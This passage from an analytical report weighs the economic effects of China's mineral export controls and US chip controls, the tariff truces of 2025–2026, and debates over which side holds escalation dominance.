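5. Extend controls to more minerals and refined products, such as hafnium and niobium.
6. Replace licences with outright bans and close the loopholes.
7. Restrict foreign travel by Chinese metallurgists and engineers, whose skills other countries need.

Hendrix thought outright bans would do the most damage, but that Washington was best prepared for them. China would lose export income and the information about American industry that it gets from licence applications. Beijing took the fifth step within months, in the October 2025 package. Its two-month renewals also have much the same effect on mining investors as the fourth step, whether or not Beijing intends that.

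The memo is more pessimistic about building alternative supplies than about the early trade losses. World demand was recently about 1,200 tonnes a year for dysprosium and 340 tonnes for terbium, which leaves room for very few producers. American demand for the controlled minerals is less than a tenth of China's exports. A new American refinery would therefore need foreign customers, as well as years of steady policy and prices to recover its costs. Hendrix thought the Trump administration's habit of abruptly changing trade policy made both harder to get.

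### Testing the $3.4 billion estimate

The best-known forecast of harm comes from the US Geological Survey. Its *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimated that the American economy would lose $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion, if China stopped all net exports of gallium and germanium to every country for a year. The ban China actually imposed covered only the United States.

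The USGS team subtracted China's exports from the rest of the world's supply and added back stockpiles and spare capacity. They then estimated how far the price would have to rise for demand to fall to what was left. For gallium they used a price elasticity of demand of −0.53, so if the price rises to 2.6 times its old level, buyers take 2.6^−0.53, or about 60%, of what they took before. The team assumed that American firms would lose the same share of their supply as everyone else, and used tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace the shortage through the economy.

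If China cut off only gallium, the forecast US loss would be $3.1 billion, or about 0.013% of US output in 2021. Nearly all of that would come from goods that firms could not make for lack of gallium. Higher prices would account for only 6%, or roughly $190 million, because a chip contains so little of the metal. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends mostly on whether American firms ran short.

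*Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a 2026 study by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concludes that they did not. The table compares the forecast with the study's findings and Wachtmeister's.

| | USGS forecast for a total cut-off | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price outside China | Up more than 150% | Up 365% in Europe at its peak |
| Germanium price outside China | Up 26% | Up 400% in Europe at its peak |
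| China's gallium exports | Zero | Raw metal down 66% on average, and near zero in 2025; processed metal down 4% |
| US gallium use | Down about 40% | Stable, with small rises in most years |

Prices rose much more than the model predicted, even though some exports continued. Germanium was the bigger surprise. The USGS team thought stockpiles could offset a loss of 58% of China's exports with no effect on the price, but exports fell by about 60% and the price quintupled. Some of the increase had other causes, since germanium also became more expensive inside China, but buyers outside China were probably hoarding the metal when the team had assumed they would release it.

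American firms kept up their gallium use by buying elsewhere. Their imports of gallium metal nearly quadrupled in value in 2025, to $15 million, mainly from Canada, Japan and Germany. China's share of those imports had already dropped from 55% in 2016–19 to about a fifth by 2022, before the controls began. Firms in the United States also made more gallium arsenide wafers, the thin discs from which some chips are cut.

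The Takshashila study makes a convincing case that the ban did not cause an immediate shortage of gallium, but its broader conclusion that China's policy failed is less well supported. US imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. China's controls may not be the main cause, since it makes a much smaller share of the world's wafers than of its raw gallium, but the drop is too large to ignore. Official US gallium consumption is also only about 20 tonnes a year, while CSIS estimates that the true figure could be as high as 200 tonnes once imported wafers, magnets and LEDs are included. A shortage could appear in those products first. For germanium, no official consumption figures exist. The study infers from imports, recycling and stockpiles that use held up, then calls this "evident", which is too strong.

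CSIS makes the more basic objection that refiners in Japan and elsewhere still start with Chinese gallium or with scrap, and that a firm selling to Americans risks losing its Chinese supply if MOFCOM finds out. On this view, the United States was relying partly on stockpiles until the suspension eased supply. CSIS overstates its case by citing an $8 billion loss from a gallium embargo, the top of the USGS range rather than its central estimate. But it does have evidence that the controls hurt particular companies. Henkel, a German maker of industrial adhesives, had to suspend contracted deliveries because of the antimony controls, and some South Korean firms waited months for gallium licences.

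### Did rare earths break the pattern?

Rare-earth magnets caused the most alarm of any controlled product, and the alarm was briefly justified. China makes 93% of the strongest type. Its magnet exports fell by 73% in May 2025, the month after it began requiring export licences, and buyers had fewer alternatives than they had for gallium. According to reports from that July, magnets made outside China cost about 30% more than Chinese ones.

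The shortage eased quickly. By July and August exports were back above their earlier average, and the United States was again among the main buyers. Customs data cannot show how many factories cut production in the meantime. A two-month gap can do far more damage than the value of the missing goods suggests, because a carmaker cannot finish a car without a magnet worth a few dollars.

Raw rare earths did not recover in the same way. Exports of dysprosium oxide resumed only in August 2025, almost entirely to South Korea, and the European price was 289% higher than before the controls. Average exports of yttrium oxide fell by half, and shipments to the United States, Germany and the Netherlands had not restarted by October. American buyers lost little directly, because they had imported very little dysprosium oxide and mostly bought dysprosium inside finished magnets. A company trying to make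 magnets outside China would be hurt much more. By selling finished magnets but holding back the oxide, Beijing supplies its current customers while making it harder for anyone else to do so.

The rare earth controls thus differed from earlier ones more in how quickly they hurt buyers than in lasting losses. Wachtmeister found that the tightest restrictions were still those on gallium, germanium and antimony, which drew far less attention. Buyers of those metals could turn to stockpiles, scrap and third-country sellers, while magnet buyers had much less to fall back on when the licences stopped.

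## Who gains if the two sides escalate?

When China held back rare-earth magnets in 2025, carmakers abroad ran short of a part they needed and Chinese magnet makers lost sales. Economists disagree about whether shortages or lost sales make a government back down first. A country has escalation dominance, a term from Cold War nuclear strategy, if it can raise the stakes at each step while hurting itself less than its opponent. In April 2025 PIIE's president, Adam Posen, argued that China had it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Washington was in the stronger position. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher who studies Chinese industrial policy, replied that neither side dominated. Events since then count most heavily against Bessent's view. They support Posen's on tariffs but less clearly on chips, where Washington also has goods to withhold.

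### Lost sales and lost goods

When Beijing retaliated, Bessent said it was "playing with a pair of twos". Americans sell China about a fifth of what they buy from it, so he reasoned that Washington has far more imports to tax and that matching tariffs should hurt Chinese exporters more than American ones.

In *Trade Wars Are Easy to Lose*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Posen argued that the trade balance gives China the advantage. If trade stops, China loses money from sales. It can cope by spending less, finding other customers, sharing the burden across its population or drawing on savings, and it saves more than it invests. The United States loses goods such as medicines, cheap chips and critical minerals. American buyers cannot replace some of these in the short run, so the damage falls hard on particular industries, towns and households. The United States also relies on foreign capital,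 and Posen warned that erratic tariffs could scare investors away and push up the interest on its debt. A near-total halt to imports from China would bring stagflation, in which output shrinks while prices rise.

Posen makes lost income sound less painful than it is. The losses fall on particular factories and towns, and a bankrupt exporter in Guangdong gains nothing from national savings unless Beijing passes the money on. Many of the goods China sells, such as clothes and toys, are also easy to buy elsewhere. His argument depends on a short list of goods that are hard to replace, and a country can make such goods without running a trade surplus. By the same reasoning, Washington is strong wherever Americans are the sellers, as with AI chips and chip-design software. Edward Fishman, also in Foreign Affairs, argues that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly. Nvidia has more than 85% of the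 market for AI chips and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, so each side has a chokepoint.

In *Double-edged swords in the US-China Cold War*, Chan argued that both governments were bluffing. Every weapon hurts its user too, so he looked at the "balance of pain" for each one. China believes restricting minerals hurts the United States more than itself, and the United States believes chip controls hurt China more. Very high tariffs on all Chinese goods hurt both. He thought neither country could dominate, because both had already moved beyond trade measures and there was almost no limit to what they could try next. The economist Scott Sumner mostly agreed in a post for Econlib, but he thought the Chinese public would tolerate more hardship than the American public.

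### The tariff fight of spring 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, and China matched it two days later. The United States then added 91 percentage points in two steps, and China matched those too, according to a chronology by the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, both governments cancelled the 91 points and suspended 24 of the original 34 for 90 days. China also agreed to suspend or cancel the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April.

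Even terms are a poor result for a government that started the fight expecting to win. According to an essay published by WITA, a Washington trade association, China could withstand tariff pain for longer. Chan told The Wire China that he had not expected the two sides to reset so quickly.

The highest tariffs lasted only weeks, so the episode did not test Posen's forecast of stagflation. It also did not isolate the effect of tariffs, because China had begun to require licences for rare-earth exports on 4 April. Bown and Keynes (2026), in *How to Win a Trade War*, trace those licences to the first Trump administration, when China answered tariffs with tariffs and learned that it needed something stronger. It then built the bureaucracy to restrict its own exports. On this account, Beijing had concluded several years before Posen published the same view that withholding goods hurts more than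 refusing to buy them.

### What each side gave up

The day after the Geneva statement, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would break American export rules, though it later softened the press release. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a CSIS paper, reports that China then stopped exporting rare earths entirely, but customs data show that some magnets still left the country. Washington halted sales of chip-design software, aircraft equipment and ethane, a raw material for plastics that has no clear link to national security.

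The two sides settled in London in June. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had responded to Beijing's complaints about export controls in a negotiation. Washington had always insisted that the controls were a security matter and not negotiable. CSIS counts among the American concessions licences for Nvidia's H20, a weakened AI chip designed for China that Washington had barred in April. Cui dates that decision to July, just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, so lobbying may have mattered as much as minerals. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China.

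The next round began on 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Cui estimates that this "affiliates rule" raised the number of Chinese organisations under US controls from just over 1,100 to many thousands. China replied ten days later with its broadest rare-earth controls. Within weeks, both sides suspended their new rules for a year.

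| Talks | US concessions | Chinese concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cancelled 91 points of tariffs and suspended 24 | The same, plus a pause on non-tariff measures taken since 2 April |
| London, June 2025 | Lifted the halts on design software, ethane and aircraft equipment; H20 licences followed | Promised to approve rare-earth licences that met its rules |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule | Suspended the October rare-earth package |
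| Washington, September 2026 | Extended the truce by two months | Extended the truce by two months |

Most of these concessions withdrew measures the same government had imposed only weeks earlier, so a comparison with March 2025 is more informative. By that comparison, China has gained more. It has kept the rare-earth licences it introduced in April 2025. The United States has kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but it has also begun to license Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

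CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that the Busan truce left Beijing with the upper hand. Chris McGuire argued instead in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the United States has escalation dominance, partly because of the affiliates rule. Washington suspended the rule too soon for anyone to know how much damage it would have done, so McGuire could still be right about American power but have overestimated Washington's willingness to use it.

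CSIS worries more about how the bargaining affected the controls themselves. Allies have less reason to copy a security measure that Washington may trade away for farm sales. Sales of design software stopped for only a few weeks, but Beijing redirected funding to Chinese developers and kept up the effort after sales resumed.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. After the September summit they proposed $60 billion of tariff cuts, but negotiators had not settled them when AsiaOne published *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). According to the same report, courts have struck down the emergency tariffs of 2025. Washington plans to replace them with tariffs under Section 301, a law that requires an investigation first, so Trump could not easily repeat the rapid increases of spring 2025.

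By the November summit in Shenzhen, China was on track to meet its soybean pledge but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In the same article, a former Chinese diplomat said Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington turns tougher.

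Washington did turn tougher when a new US rule on Chinese access to AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met. MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), yet later that month it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium sales to the United States. If China could escalate at every step with little harm to itself, this was an obvious moment to do so. Beijing may be waiting for the truce to expire on 10 January, or it may think retaliation would hurt China too much. Its restraint so far fits Chan's account better than Posen's.

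### Who is escalating?

Many in Washington called China's October 2025 controls a disproportionate escalation, and US officials said they came "out of the blue". Cui, who sits on an expert group that advises MOFCOM, considers them reciprocal. He counts about 20 new American restrictions between the Madrid talks in mid-September and 9 October, including the affiliates rule. China's package included its own 50% ownership rule and extended to foreign-made goods, following an American rule that Cui traces to 1959.

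Cui is persuasive about the form of the rules and the provocation, but less so about scale. He calls the Chinese system more restrained partly because it does not single out one country, but that feature also spread the harm to manufacturers in countries outside the dispute. The American rules also reach into other countries, but mainly to stop goods from getting to China.

The starting date also affects which side seems to have acted first. Cui's list makes the October measures look like a reply to those of September. A list that began in May 2025 would show Washington cutting off design software after China had slowed its rare-earth exports, and one that began in 2022 would start with American chip controls. Both governments also object to powers they claim for themselves. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry condemned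 the latest US rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", 13 months after Beijing had claimed similar jurisdiction.

### Bown and Keynes on fighting well

Keynes, a *Financial Times* columnist, wrote *How to Win a Trade War* with PIIE's Chad Bown, who was chief economist at the State Department under President Biden. In a June 2026 interview about the book, Keynes said that ten years ago they would have told governments that no one wins a trade war and that the best strategy is not to fight. They now think governments are "forced to fight", and that winning may only mean keeping their own losses small.

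Bown blames the conflict more on a change in China than on Trump. In a 2020 speech, Xi described an economy that would rely less on foreign suppliers while other countries came to rely on China's. Chinese policy has since moved that way, and in 2025 Beijing cut off exports that other countries needed. The paper predicts that the conflict will outlast Trump because three US administrations in a row have treated China as a structural problem.

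Keynes doubts the usual advice to find and fix every weak point in a supply chain, because companies often don't know who supplies their suppliers, or won't tell the government. Keynes therefore suggests that a country also needs a few strengths it can threaten to use, as China does with rare earths. But the US and China are both already building and using such strengths, and the result is the arms race that CSIS describes. A threat deters only if the other side expects restraint in return, and neither government has shown much restraint since 2025.

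Bown also wants a different test for subsidies. Economists usually ask whether the money made firms more productive, as Branstetter and Li did for Made in China 2025. Bown says China uses subsidies to win market share, so other governments should also ask whether their own subsidies keep alternative suppliers in business. This overlaps with Posen's view that it is "wildly reckless" to cut off trade before securing other suppliers, since Bown and Keynes are asking how to secure them. When their interviewer doubted that politicians could manage such careful policies, Bown said the interviewer was right in general.

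### How long will mineral leverage last?

Hendrix thought a new American refinery would need steady policy and prices, and a truce that runs for two months at a time offers little of either. Bown's account of the US CHIPS Act suggests that money alone won't solve this. Tax credits helped bring advanced chip factories to the United States, but the law did little to create demand for their chips, and Nvidia and AMD still choose TSMC. A subsidised magnet plant could have the same problem if carmakers return to Chinese magnets whenever licences are easy to get. Keynes thinks modest, well-aimed tariffs might lead companies to switch suppliers, though she concedes that goods often just take another route.

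Japan's experience suggests China's leverage could last a long time. China first withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, so Japanese firms have had longer than anyone to prepare. Yet Japan was evidently still buying a good deal from China 15 years later. When China restricted exports to Japan again in January 2026, its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78% in two months, according to CSIS. That drop does not show that factories stopped, and stockpiles may have limited the damage.

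If Fishman is right that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, China's power would fade once new suppliers could meet a substantial minority of buyers' demand. That is more plausible for common rare earths than for dysprosium or terbium, whose markets are tiny.

### US chip controls in December 2026

After the Busan truce, Washington in effect stopped issuing export controls that affected China. The November 2026 rule ended that pause. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS 2026). It came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia in a scandal involving an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

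Chinese AI companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the old rules allowed because no chip entered China. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China now needs a licence for the chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule also makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to use foreign foundries. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

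Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates the effects of looser or stricter controls. The table shows how much computing power the United States would have for each unit available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent chips through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
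| Stricter: no H200 licences, and strong action against smuggling and remote access | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls look better in every column, but the comparison assumes that they don't affect how fast Chinese output grows. Huang and others argue that the controls speed up that growth. If strict controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, though strict controls would still give Washington a much larger lead in 2027. That larger lead could be decisive if AI systems soon learn to build their own successors, as some supporters of strict controls expect, but it could matter much less if progress is gradual.

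The trade-off also depends on which of Martin Chorzempa's three AI races Washington most wants to win. Less computing power should slow Chinese labs at the frontier, but it matters less for the spread of their open-weight models abroad. The new licence requirement also makes American chips harder to buy in countries such as Brazil.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled middle course between the two policies, partly because US officials fear Chinese retaliation. If Rhodium is right, China's mineral controls are already protecting some of its access to American chips, even while Beijing keeps many of those controls suspended.
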